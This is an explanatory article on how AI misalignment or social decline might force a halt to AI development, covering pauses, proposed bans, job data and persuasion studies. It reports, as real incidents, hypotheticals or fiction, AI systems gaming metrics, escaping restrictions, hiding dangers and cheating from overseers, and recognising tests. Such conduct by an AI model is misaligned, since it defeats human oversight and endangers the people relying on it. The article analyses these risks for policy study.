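# Scenarios in which AI misalignment or social harm forces a halt to AI development

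## What a forced halt is and the steps that lead to one

In a forced halt to artificial intelligence (AI) development, events, failures or authorities stop developers who would otherwise have continued building more capable systems. No authority has so far stopped the whole field. Individual companies have stopped parts of their own work for days or weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Sanders and Congressman Casar introduced in the United States Congress in September 2026, would stop much more. Most writers who expect a halt argue either that developers will fail to make their systems trustworthy or that the damage to work, trust and public institutions will grow beyond what people tolerate. Others expect societies to absorb the damage and carry on.

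### The basic terms

Developers train a modern AI model rather than program it line by line. In a training run, they pass large amounts of data through the model and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until its output improves. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers, divides training into pre-training, the early stage that uses the most computing power, and post-training, which refines the model's behaviour, for instance by rewarding desirable outputs (reinforcement learning). A company can stop one stage and continue the other. Running a finished model is called inference. Compute is the computing power used for training and inference, and the word often also covers the chips, software and data centres that supply it.

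The same survey's glossary defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Misalignment here means that a system pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers and users did not intend. A model that does exactly what its developers and users intend may still put other people out of work, which could give the public a reason to call for a halt even without misalignment.

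A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no fixed threshold of size or compute for the frontier, and lets the boundary move with the technology and with the tools and permissions that people give a model. This flexibility suits research but is hard for a court to apply, so legislators use a number. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), the House version of the Sanders–Casar bill generally covers any system whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations, a figure that a new cabinet secretary would adjust every year. Comparisons in *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank CFG, suggest that this is roughly the scale of GPT-4, a model from 2023. The bill would therefore cover models well below the frontier of late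 2026.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Sanders and Casar use a lower threshold, matching human performance across a broad range of tasks. One route to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. *AI Survival Stories*, a philosophical paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne on how humanity might survive AI, explains that this worries people because each gain in the systems' intelligence also raises the rate of further gains, so growth could become exponential. Such rapid growth would also leave less time to notice trouble and stop.

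### What people mean by a "pause"

A pause is a stop meant to be temporary. In public debate, people use the word for anything from a single product decision to a treaty, and sometimes for bans with no end date.

| What stops | Who decides | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| One release | The company, or a regulator with power to block it | Training, and use of the model inside the company |
| One training run | The company | Its other runs, its research and its products |
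| Frontier work across one company | The company | Everything at rival companies; sales of models already on the market |
| Advanced development in one country (a national moratorium) | The legislature or government | Smaller models, and all work abroad |
| Advanced development everywhere (a worldwide ban) | Governments, by agreement | Whatever the agreement permits |

Shelving a release is the step the public notices most readily, but it may slow development the least, because staff can still use the model to build its successor. Withholding only part of a release does even less. In one of CFG's scenarios, a fictional company publishes a model but withholds the software that lets it carry out tasks reliably with little supervision, and volunteers quickly write their own. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published proposals that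 address the internal use of new models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists among them a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones.

Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This hold on a single run fits his wider aim of a slowdown, in which development continues at a deliberately lower rate. He called a general stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

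In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training of its strongest models because a research model had exploited a faulty setting to get partly onto the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days and covered both reinforcement learning and internal inference, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI still ran teams of AI agents during the pause, having them try to break out of their restricted environments to find security weaknesses.

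A moratorium is a legal ban that lasts for a set time or until developers or officials meet a set condition. Under the one in the House bill, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its full staff and its safety rules. The list does not include systems already on the market, so customers could presumably keep using them as they are. The same bill would also ban superintelligence permanently. Both chambers' versions went to committee and neither has become law; Sanders intends to revive the legislation in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. He and other lawmakers had earlier proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres, which would have stopped construction but let developers keep training on the machines they had.

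*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a worldwide ban. Cappelen and colleagues describe how far such a ban could go. Governments might keep existing systems and forbid research into stronger ones, forbid machine learning altogether, or even outlaw programming languages. Society would lose the least under the mildest version, but permitted work would be hardest to separate from forbidden work.

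### Forced, chosen, or stuck

AI could also stop advancing because the science proves too hard. Cappelen and colleagues call this a technical plateau and distinguish it from a "cultural plateau", in which humanity bans further research. They say a ban could come about in at least three ways: people reflect on the danger and conclude that it is too great, AI systems persuade people to stop, or accidents convince them to. A forced halt is most like a ban prompted by accidents, but it also includes halts caused by slow social damage and halts by a single company.

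OpenAI's September stop is a small example of a forced halt. The company was training its models and, as far as anyone can tell, would have continued if not for the escape. The only examples of a halt chosen on reflection come from fiction or analogy. CFG imagines a world in 2032 that has secured abundance and avoided catastrophe, and that slows AI down to decide what future is worth having. Cappelen and colleagues offer the abolition of chattel slavery as a precedent. They also describe a less noble version, in which those in power ban further AI because it threatens the order that favours them.

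The nearest historical case of a plateau is the first "AI winter". According to *A brief history of AI* (2021), two government reports, the American ALPAC report of 1966 and the British Lighthill report of 1973, were grim about the field's prospects. Both governments cut their support for university research, and DARPA, the American defence research agency, began to demand timelines and deliverables. The slump lasted until the 1980s. It is not a pure case, because both money and ideas ran short, and Cappelen and colleagues allow that a lack of funding could count as either kind of plateau. But nobody had forbidden the research, so anyone with a better method and a willing funder could resume work immediately.

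A halt is "forced" for developers who are made to stop against their will. If a parliament passed a ban after years of calm debate, the halt would still be forced for a company that opposed it.

### The five links, in one invented case

Five things have to happen for harm to lead to a halt. First, an AI system does harm or fails in an alarming way. People recognise that AI caused it. Someone with the power to stop development decides to do so. Authorities enforce the decision against those who would continue. Finally, the halt has to last long enough to be useful and end when it meets some sensible test, called its exit condition.

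Suppose a power company lets an AI agent set the limits at which its substations report a fault. Managers score the agent on how few faults the substations report. Over the autumn the agent gradually raises the limits, so reported faults fall while the equipment overheats. In January a transformer burns out and the failure spreads. About 600,000 homes lose electricity for four days, and 90 people die of cold.

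The agent pursued a clean record when its owners wanted a sound grid, which is misalignment as defined above. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reserves "misalignment" for systems that knowingly act against their developers' intent. It separates misuse, where a person means to do harm, from accidents, where nobody realises what will follow, and might count the blackout as an accident. An engineer on a routine visit in December could have prevented the blackout by spotting the new limits and resetting them. Cappelen and colleagues think a near-accident might be enough to bring about a ban. People would have to hear of it first, though, and this one would have been recorded only in an internal memo.

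The ninety deaths lead to an inquiry, which correctly finds that the transformer was forty years old, that the cold broke records, and that a supervisor approved the AI agent's changes without reading them. Cappelen and colleagues warn that there is always a temptation to blame an accident on human error. If the inquiry lists the agent fourth among six contributing causes, few people will conclude that AI killed anyone.

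Suppose the inquiry does clearly blame the agent. The developer releases a corrected version within two weeks, and the energy ministry requires an engineer to approve every change of limits. Most ministers consider the matter settled. According to Cappelen and colleagues, an accident promotes a ban only if no easy adjustment to the system would have prevented it, and here one would have. To go further, the government would have to believe that every frontier model has the same flaw, including those its hospitals and tax offices depend on, and that the danger outweighs the models' benefits.

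It does come to believe this, and parliament bans all training above a compute threshold. Two of the country's three developers comply. The third rents chips abroad and trains there, and the law never applied to a foreign rival. Each developer stands to gain from its own progress while everyone shares the risk, so the two that comply soon ask why they should lose customers for no gain in safety. Exemptions follow, and within a year the ban has little effect.

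In another scenario, the neighbouring countries join the ban and training stops. The law says that the ban ends once the regulator has approved safety tests. After five months, under pressure from investors, the regulator approves tests that the grid agent would have passed. Developers have meanwhile kept stockpiling chips, so the first model they train after the ban is far larger than the one they had to abandon. This build-up of unused chips and methods is called an overhang. A ban with no exit condition could fail more quietly, by lasting only until the next government drops it.

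If each of the five links had a four-in-five chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These figures, like the blackout, are invented. A halt needs every link to hold, whereas in Cappelen and colleagues' model of survival, any one of four layers of safety is enough. Real odds would vary with the size of the harm. A disaster that killed a million people would make recognition, decision and enforcement all more likely than a four-day blackout would. The chain can also start again with the next accident, perhaps with the earlier inquiry's report already available.

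### Adaptation, and the use of scenarios

The rival expectation is continued adaptation, in which people change their laws, defences, work and habits to live with AI's effects while development goes on. Societies have often tolerated harm. Cappelen and colleagues point out that air pollution kills roughly 7 million people a year and cars over a million, yet governments have not systematically banned polluting devices or cars. In its "Take-off" scenario, CFG imagines the same response to a much more frightening harm. Terrorists use an AI model without safeguards to design a virus and release it at an airport. A lockdown contains the outbreak, but a few travellers die and crowds protest in fury. Governments crack down on laboratories, monitor wastewater and order ultraviolet disinfection in public buildings, but nobody stops AI development. By 2030, AI systems are running whole organisations.

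These stories are scenarios, in which the writer works out a consistent course of events from chosen assumptions so that readers can see what their plans depend on. They differ from forecasts, which give the probability or timing of an event and can be checked later. CFG builds five scenarios, each with two endings, by varying whether AI-automated research speeds up progress and whether one actor or many control it. It offers them for testing policies against a range of futures and calls its numbers directional. Adding detail makes a scenario more vivid but less probable, because every added event must also happen.

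Few forecasts of AI deserve much trust. *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats a plateau, a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible by 2030, because the outcome depends on technical breakthroughs, economic conditions and how institutions respond. A scenario can still be useful if its dates are wrong. CFG's "Plateau" scenario has progress levelling off by late 2026, with major incidents still rare. The Straits Times reports that by October 2026 OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so that part of the forecast has held up poorly. But in one of the scenario's endings, a research collective strips the safeguards from a freely downloadable model and hackers use the uncensored versions. A ministry can still ask whether its own networks would cope with that.

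## How AI could deepen social decline, and whether decline leads to a halt

Social decline is a lasting fall in employment, trust, working institutions or people's ability to govern themselves. AI systems could cause it without an accident if employers, audiences and officials come to prefer AI to people. Some people who expect a halt to AI development think the public will refuse to accept this decline. But people who have lost their work and their faith in government may also have lost the means to force a halt.

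### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want. One is that people deliberately control them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The other, which may matter more, is that these systems have always needed people to run them. Firms need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only when people believe them and pass them on. This need protects people, but the protection is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If machines take over the work, people lose that protection, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

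In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Pay for labour accounts for about 60%, a share that has barely changed in a century. People therefore do most of the production and buy most of what is produced, using money they earn by working. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to harder ones. AI could take over the harder ones too. A company that insisted on human review of every decision would then lose business to a faster rival. An expert takes years to train, whereas anyone with enough compute can copy an AI system, and employers pay no social security contributions for it. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, and strikes no longer put pressure on employers who can manage without the strikers.

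Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a harsher outcome. In the milder one, people stay well off through investments or state payments, and the economy grows quickly, but they have less and less say in what it produces. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, until many people cannot afford necessities, even though the economy looks rich.

The argument about culture is that customs, beliefs and stories evolve by competing to spread, and until now they have needed people to spread them. A belief that ruined the community holding it tended to die out with that community, which limited the damage. AI systems can write, recommend and repeat material themselves, so a harmful ideology might keep spreading even after ruining its believers. AI systems can also test many versions of a message and keep whichever best exploits people's biases. Societies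 took decades to grow wary of spam and social media propaganda, and they would have less time to grow wary of convincing fake video or AI companions that flatter their users' politics. People who each get their news from a personal AI system may also share fewer facts on which to base a debate.

Governments, too, have served citizens partly out of need. They paid for schools and extended political rights in part because they wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers. "Rentier states", which live on oil or similar revenue, depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to listen to them less. A government funded by taxes on AI companies could also become less responsive. Police officers and soldiers can refuse an order, and a government that automated its security forces would lose that check. Legislators might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means.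 Citizens can question a human official, but they may not be able to follow an AI system's reasoning without another AI system to explain it. Elections would still take place but would have less and less effect on decisions.

By then, returning the work to people would be hard. People stop learning a skill once they expect machines to have it, so fewer people would be able to do the work. Some activities might come to require an AI system the way a court case now requires a lawyer. A tax office that had dismissed its caseworkers would have to stop collecting tax if it switched off its software.

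These systems can check one another, as when governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same links can also spread harm. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence both legislation and public attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing workers could do the same. Even a well-meant attempt to fix one system can shift the problem to another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. People can still buy food, but the government no longer needs their taxes, and it now controls their livelihood. If it also polices AI propaganda, it gains power over what they hear. Giving voters more direct control would protect them from the government, but it would also make successful propaganda more damaging.

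This could happen without a plot by AI systems or their makers, if each firm, ministry and household takes the option that works best for it at the time. These incentives also make the process hard to resist. Laws could require human oversight or limit what AI systems may own, but the more such limits cost, the more people gain by evading them, and countries that adopted them alone could fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, though they think people can still intervene today.

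Much of the argument depends on whether people hold power because they are useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians still seek their votes. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a government's new source of income. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its schools, courts and army, and no state has yet been able to do without its people, so the comparison with rentier states is only a partial test. The argument also assumes that AI will become better or cheaper than people at nearly everything, which employment figures do not yet show.

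### Two published scenarios

In February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research and Alap Shah published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay in the form of a memo from June 2028. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) summarises the scenario, in which AI agents have replaced much of the white-collar workforce and consumer spending has collapsed. In the essay, according to Baseline Crypto's *Is the Global Intelligence Crisis a Crypto Opportunity*, unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500 index of American shares falls 38% from its 2026 peak. The decline feeds itself because workers without wages buy less. The essay's preface, reprinted in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". Investors still took it seriously, and Bloomberg thought it might have contributed to a fall in the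 market that week.

The story holds only if AI becomes as capable as its enthusiasts hope, companies adopt it within about two years, and the money they save on wages stays out of circulation. Within days, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal that blamed the alarm on ignorance of basic macroeconomics, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. The assumption about wage savings does look weak. If a company halves its wage bill, it can cut prices, pay dividends, invest or pay more tax, and each of these leaves someone else with more money. Total spending would still fall if the gains went to rich shareholders who saved most of them and the government did nothing. That could happen, but a government facing 10% unemployment would have strong reasons to act.

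In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue that courts, universities and the press work because people within them cooperate, explain their decisions and answer for them, and because members can challenge how things are done. A student rejected by a committee can ask its members why, but if they merely passed on a score from an AI system, they may have no reason to give her. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey said that the harm does not depend on misuse, because the design of AI systems is itself incompatible with such institutions. Their paper ends with a warning that without rules on AI "the only remaining roads lead to institutional dissolution", as quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's notice of the paper (2025).

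This argument is based on how institutions work and gives no dates or rates, so it is harder to test than Citrini's. It also leaves open how much of the damage AI would do. A review of the paper and a response by Andrew Perlman, published in the legal journal Jotwell, notes that polls have shown public trust in institutions falling year after year. Some of that fall came before chatbots. A judge who reads an AI's draft critically and rewrites it is still using her own judgement, much as she would with a clerk's draft. The danger is greatest where officials have too many cases to read the drafts properly, which is also where AI saves them the most time.

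### What has happened to jobs

The best-known evidence of lost work comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). They used records from ADP, an American payroll company, to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far AI could do their tasks, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

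Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81), compared with a gap of 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

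The employment gap for young workers comes mainly from firms hiring fewer of them. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising in those where people use it as an aid. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI reproduces textbook knowledge well, which is most of what new graduates offer, but struggles with what people learn through practice. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, some of it began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap.

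Remote work is the main rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. A manager finds it harder to supervise and teach a beginner through a screen, so a firm whose staff work from home may prefer people who already know the job. The effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate because they affect the same occupations. Software developers rank near the top for both AI exposure and remote work, and janitors near the bottom. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tried to separate them with records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Taken alone, a difference of two standard deviations between occupations in either kind of exposure predicts a drop of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When both are in the same model, the effect of remote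 work remains, while the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero.

Other researchers also doubt that AI is the main cause. The economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared. Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm to those in occupations exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young job seekers* (2026).

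Brynjolfsson and colleagues made their own adjustment for remote work and found that the gap remained. However, one team counts young employees up to mid-2026, while the other looks at who gets hired up to 2025. Remote work doesn't readily explain why the gap grew by four points after July 2025, or why it is concentrated where people use AI to replace tasks. But the decline also began earlier than AI would readily explain. Both causes probably contribute, and nobody has yet measured their shares convincingly.

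Two national studies cited in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, from Denmark and the United States, found no discernible link between AI and changes in overall employment. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) found that unemployment rose by 0.55 percentage points among graduates in occupations more exposed to AI. But the number of graduates aged 30 to 49 working in those occupations also grew, and the employment losses were among young workers without degrees. Freelance work changed sooner, according to a study of one online platform that *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on the platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Another study found that demand for freelance machine learning programmers rose by 24%.

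So far, job prospects have worsened for beginners but not for most other workers. This is far from the collapse in Citrini's essay, and the workforce as a whole keeps nearly all of its bargaining power. The longer-term worry is that fewer beginners now will mean fewer experts later, whichever technology is to blame. If AI systems filled those experts' places, employers would depend more on AI.

### How well AI persuades

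Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested persuasion more directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

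The strongest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the topics and researched them for about eight hours. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than the control chat, and the AI systems moved it another 4.6 points beyond that. After eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, 43 of the debaters tried again and were still about 4 points behind. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, professional fundraisers raised about 7 pence more per person, and AI raised about 21 pence more.

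In the opinion experiments, the AI systems' advantage over debaters came largely from volume. They wrote about 294 words per message, almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held an AI system to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants were barely more likely to suspect lies when a larger share of the claims was false. This matters more for shared facts than the win over the debaters, because it suggests that listeners will not filter out falsehoods themselves.

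Most of the effect wore off, however. When the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. When participants had a second chance to donate, about four and a half months after the first, neither AI nor human persuaders had a detectable effect. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a long conversation, which few campaigns can arrange. A single conversation will not permanently change most people's politics, but these experiments did not test whether talking to the same AI system every day might.

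### Does decline bring a halt closer?

For decline to end in a halt, people have to notice the harm, blame AI for it and still be able to make a government act. Sudden mass unemployment is the kind of decline most likely to meet all three conditions. If one worker in ten were jobless within two years, as in Citrini's essay, and employers openly said that AI had replaced them, voters would know what to blame. They would also still have most of their power, because the government would need taxes from the workers who still had jobs. A moratorium like the one that Sanders and Casar propose would gain support quickly. A market crash might also stop AI, since investors who had lost a third of their money could refuse to fund new data centres. Development would then stall without a ban, as it did in the first AI winter.

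A shortage of entry-level jobs also creates pressure for a moratorium, but less of it, because the cause is hard to see. Firms don't announce the vacancies they decide not to advertise, and a graduate who is turned down cannot tell whether AI or remote work is the reason. She may blame AI anyway, as many graduates already do according to OPB, and politicians respond to what voters believe. But a moratorium passed for this reason might not bring the jobs back. It would not if remote work is the main cause, and it might not even if AI is, because a ban on training more capable models leaves existing ones in use.

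Slow, broad replacement of workers is more likely to prevent a halt. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks and collapse only shortly before it can do every task. While wages were rising, many workers would oppose a halt to protect their raises. By the time they wanted a halt, employers would barely need them, so a general strike would achieve little. The milder outcome described earlier might never produce a majority for a halt, since national income would be growing and most people would be comfortable.

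Relief for the unemployed could further weaken the push for a halt. It is the decent response to job losses, and it would calm some of the anger that might otherwise lead to a ban. If taxes on AI companies fund it, relief also gives people a financial stake in the industry that replaced them. If a quarter of households lived on such payments, a party that proposed to stop AI development would have to explain how it would keep paying them, especially if the government had promised increases based on future AI profits. A government could avoid this dependence by funding relief from general taxation, as long as enough people still earned wages to tax.

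AI persuasion could help either side of a debate over halting AI development. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap AI persuasion might help small charities and activists against richer opponents, and a campaign for a moratorium could use it too. But AI companies decide which positions their models will argue for, which would give them an unusual advantage in a debate about their own future. The researchers also raise the possibility that a misaligned system could win over the people auditing it. A public that no longer agrees on basic facts would struggle to agree on whether AI had caused a given disaster.

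The loss of independent judgement in courts and government is the form of decline that most clearly makes a halt less likely. A ban needs legislators who understand what they are banning, inspectors who can tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one, and judges whom both sides accept. A regulator that relied on a developer's own model to read the developer's safety reports might never find grounds to intervene. If it did, the developer could challenge a decision that no official could explain. Citizens who had stopped trusting officials might also suspect that the ban was a favour to a rival.

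A society that depends on AI would find it easier to halt development than to stop using the systems it already has. A hospital that cannot work without its AI system has a strong reason to oppose switching it off, but less reason to oppose a ban on building a more capable one. The difference shrinks if existing models need regular retraining to stay secure or up to date. In that case, the House bill's ban on modifying covered systems could leave the hospital's system with a flaw that no one is allowed to fix.

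A society in decline might keep some ability to act, because judges, generals and senior officials would be among the last people AI replaced, and they could use their remaining power to protect their own positions. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to defeat these efforts, because institutions that keep people in charge would lose to faster ones that do not. That is plausible for companies and for states preparing for war, but much less so for a supreme court, which has no competitors.

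On present evidence, the harm is still small and the public's power to respond is largely intact. But that power could shrink as the harm grows, so a backlash might come too late to force a halt. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking this shift directly, using measures such as AI's share of national income, the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make, and whether people can still understand new laws without help. A legislature could now make such a measure the legal trigger for a moratorium, but a later legislature with more to lose from a halt could repeal that law.

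## Why unsolved alignment could stop development

Developers do not yet know how to make an AI system reliably pursue the aims they intend. This problem could stop development even if the public never turned against AI, and writers have given three arguments for expecting or wanting a halt. The first is that a model nobody can trust is hard to sell and risky to use in building the next one. The second is that governments should stop development before someone builds a system that people cannot control. The third is a prediction that advanced AI systems would decline to build successors whose aims might conflict with their own.

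### Models that nobody can trust with important work

A firm pays for an AI system only if the savings exceed the cost of its mistakes and of checking its work. Suppose an agent saves £40 on each task and makes one serious mistake in every 1,000. A botched order might cost £5,000, so the average loss would be £5 a task and the firm would keep the agent. A wrong dose in a hospital might cost £1 million, which would raise the average loss to £1,000 a task. The hospital would need someone to check every task, which could easily cost more than the £40 the agent saves.

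Misalignment is worse for buyers than ordinary unreliability because test results no longer reliably predict how the system will behave in use. A hospital pump that fails once in a thousand uses in testing will fail about as often on the ward, but an AI system that can recognize a test might behave well until more is at stake. If buyers came to believe this of every model on the market, developers would lose their most valuable customers, and investors would have less reason to fund larger training runs.

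The same sums show that the argument is weak, because most mistakes cost little. A developer that cannot sell to hospitals can still sell help with code, advertising and email, and use the proceeds to train its next model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes the frontier models of 2025 as easy to "jailbreak", which means wording a request so that the model ignores its developer's restrictions. Customers still bought these models, even though they also lied to users and exploited loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' best efforts.

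Developers might be more careful about letting a model help build its successor, because a hidden flaw could pass from one generation to the next. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive self-improvement can involve a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, not just one AI rewriting itself, provided that each round of improvements adds to the capacity for the next. People in such an operation can check an untrustworthy model's work, some of it easily. If the model proposes a faster training method, researchers can try it and see whether scores rise. If it proposes a way to make its successor honest, they have no comparable test, because a dishonest successor could pass most tests of honesty. Distrust would therefore slow safety research before it slowed capability research, whereas the practical argument needs it to slow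 capability research first.

Developers can also continue development after fixing the failures that customers notice. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a work of fiction, a hospital network asks an AI model to update the software in its medication dispensers. The model removes a rarely used safety check to make the software faster, and four intensive-care patients die. Its records show that it recognised the danger and told nobody. The developer, NeuroMorph, withdraws the model and raises the share of its compute devoted to safety from 4% to 9%. Within a few months it has a replacement in internal use. Its staff cannot rule out that the misalignment has only become harder to see, but a rival is pulling ahead and they feel they have no time to find out. OpenAI's real pause in September 2026 lasted 11 days and also ended without a solution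 to alignment, though with tighter security.

Companies could no longer carry on by patching their models if the same kind of failure came back after every repair, in every leading company's models, where customers could see it. If even one company's models were sound, customers would move to that company and development would continue there. Customers might also not see the failures, because training that penalises misbehaviour can teach a model to hide it. NeuroMorph's safety team finds that its models seemed to cheat less mainly because they had become better at concealing it. Each patch could therefore make the next model look more trustworthy than it is, and so keep revenue coming in. The practical argument gives good reason to expect slow adoption in hospitals and power grids, but much less reason to expect training to stop.

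### Stopping as a precaution

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned about superintelligence, does not expect the market to stop development and wants governments to do it. The MIRI researchers behind *An International Agreement* argue from roughly these premises:

1. Training produces AI agents whose aims nobody can set or inspect directly. No one knows how to edit a model's parameters to give it a chosen goal.
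2. Developers have failed at easier problems, such as preventing jailbreaks. The harder ones will probably appear only in systems so advanced that people could not recover from a failure.
3. Superintelligence could arrive before anyone solves these problems. Some independent experts give median dates between 2028 and 2033 for AI that automates AI research, and far more capable systems could follow within months or a few years.
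4. A misaligned superintelligence could permanently disempower humanity and would plausibly cause its extinction.
5. Even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. The nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.
6. Regulators and international bodies do not know how to align such a system either, so licensing developers or pooling their work would not remove the danger.

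They conclude that a halt is the only acceptable response, and have drafted a treaty to bring one about. They acknowledge that they have not fully defended the claim that developers are off track, and think it enough to show that success is far from guaranteed. The 10% figure comes from expert opinion. In a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents gave a lower chance, and none had a record of similar events to base an estimate on.

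Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) analyzed the book's argument to test a method based on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system such as a reactor is safe enough to run. On their reading, the book's central claim holds only if four subclaims are all true.

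| Subclaim | Reasons for it | Where doubt remains |
|---|---|---|
| Current techniques can reach superintelligence | Capability has risen with compute and data, and no barrier blocks the way | The trend fits the past but may not continue all the way |
| The resulting system would not be aligned with human survival | Nobody can specify or inspect its goals; power helps with almost any goal; mere indifference to people could kill them | Experiments show narrow systems learning the wrong goals, and researchers dispute whether this carries over to language models |
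| It would overpower human oversight | It would gain a decisive advantage and escape containment | Nobody can describe a future system, or the world around it, in much detail |
| The first lethal failure would be final | Extinction allows no second try, and the system would hide its aims until it had won | The claim about hiding rests largely on reasoning about what a capable system would do |

Barrett and colleagues suspect that nobody could answer every serious objection to these subclaims, but the precautionary argument does not require that. If each subclaim had a 56% chance of being true, given the ones before it, all four would hold about one time in ten (0.56⁴ ≈ 0.10). A reader who finds each step only slightly more likely than not therefore arrives at a risk that MIRI calls unacceptable, although it is well below the certainty expressed in the book's title.

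According to Barrett and colleagues, a government that accepts the danger would also need to believe that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that it has to come now. They find that the book argues for both claims much less fully than for the danger itself. The book also assumes that developers will keep using current training methods, when other methods might produce safer systems. Some people hope that AI systems will find those methods or correct their own faults. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that turning alien goals into ones compatible with human flourishing may be about as hard as building an aligned AI from scratch.

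The demand to act now depends partly on the idea that a dangerous system would hide its aims. If it did, there would be no usable warning shot (an alarming failure short of catastrophe), and waiting for one would be a mistake. Governments would have to stop a profitable industry on the basis of an argument. Their leaders would mostly have to rely on advisers, and as Barrett and colleagues note, nobody can have a track record with a kind of system that does not exist yet. Today's models fit this picture only in part. They lie and cheat, which supports the claim that training fails to align them, but developers keep catching them. A serious failure by one of these clumsier models may be the best chance of persuading a government to accept the precautionary argument.

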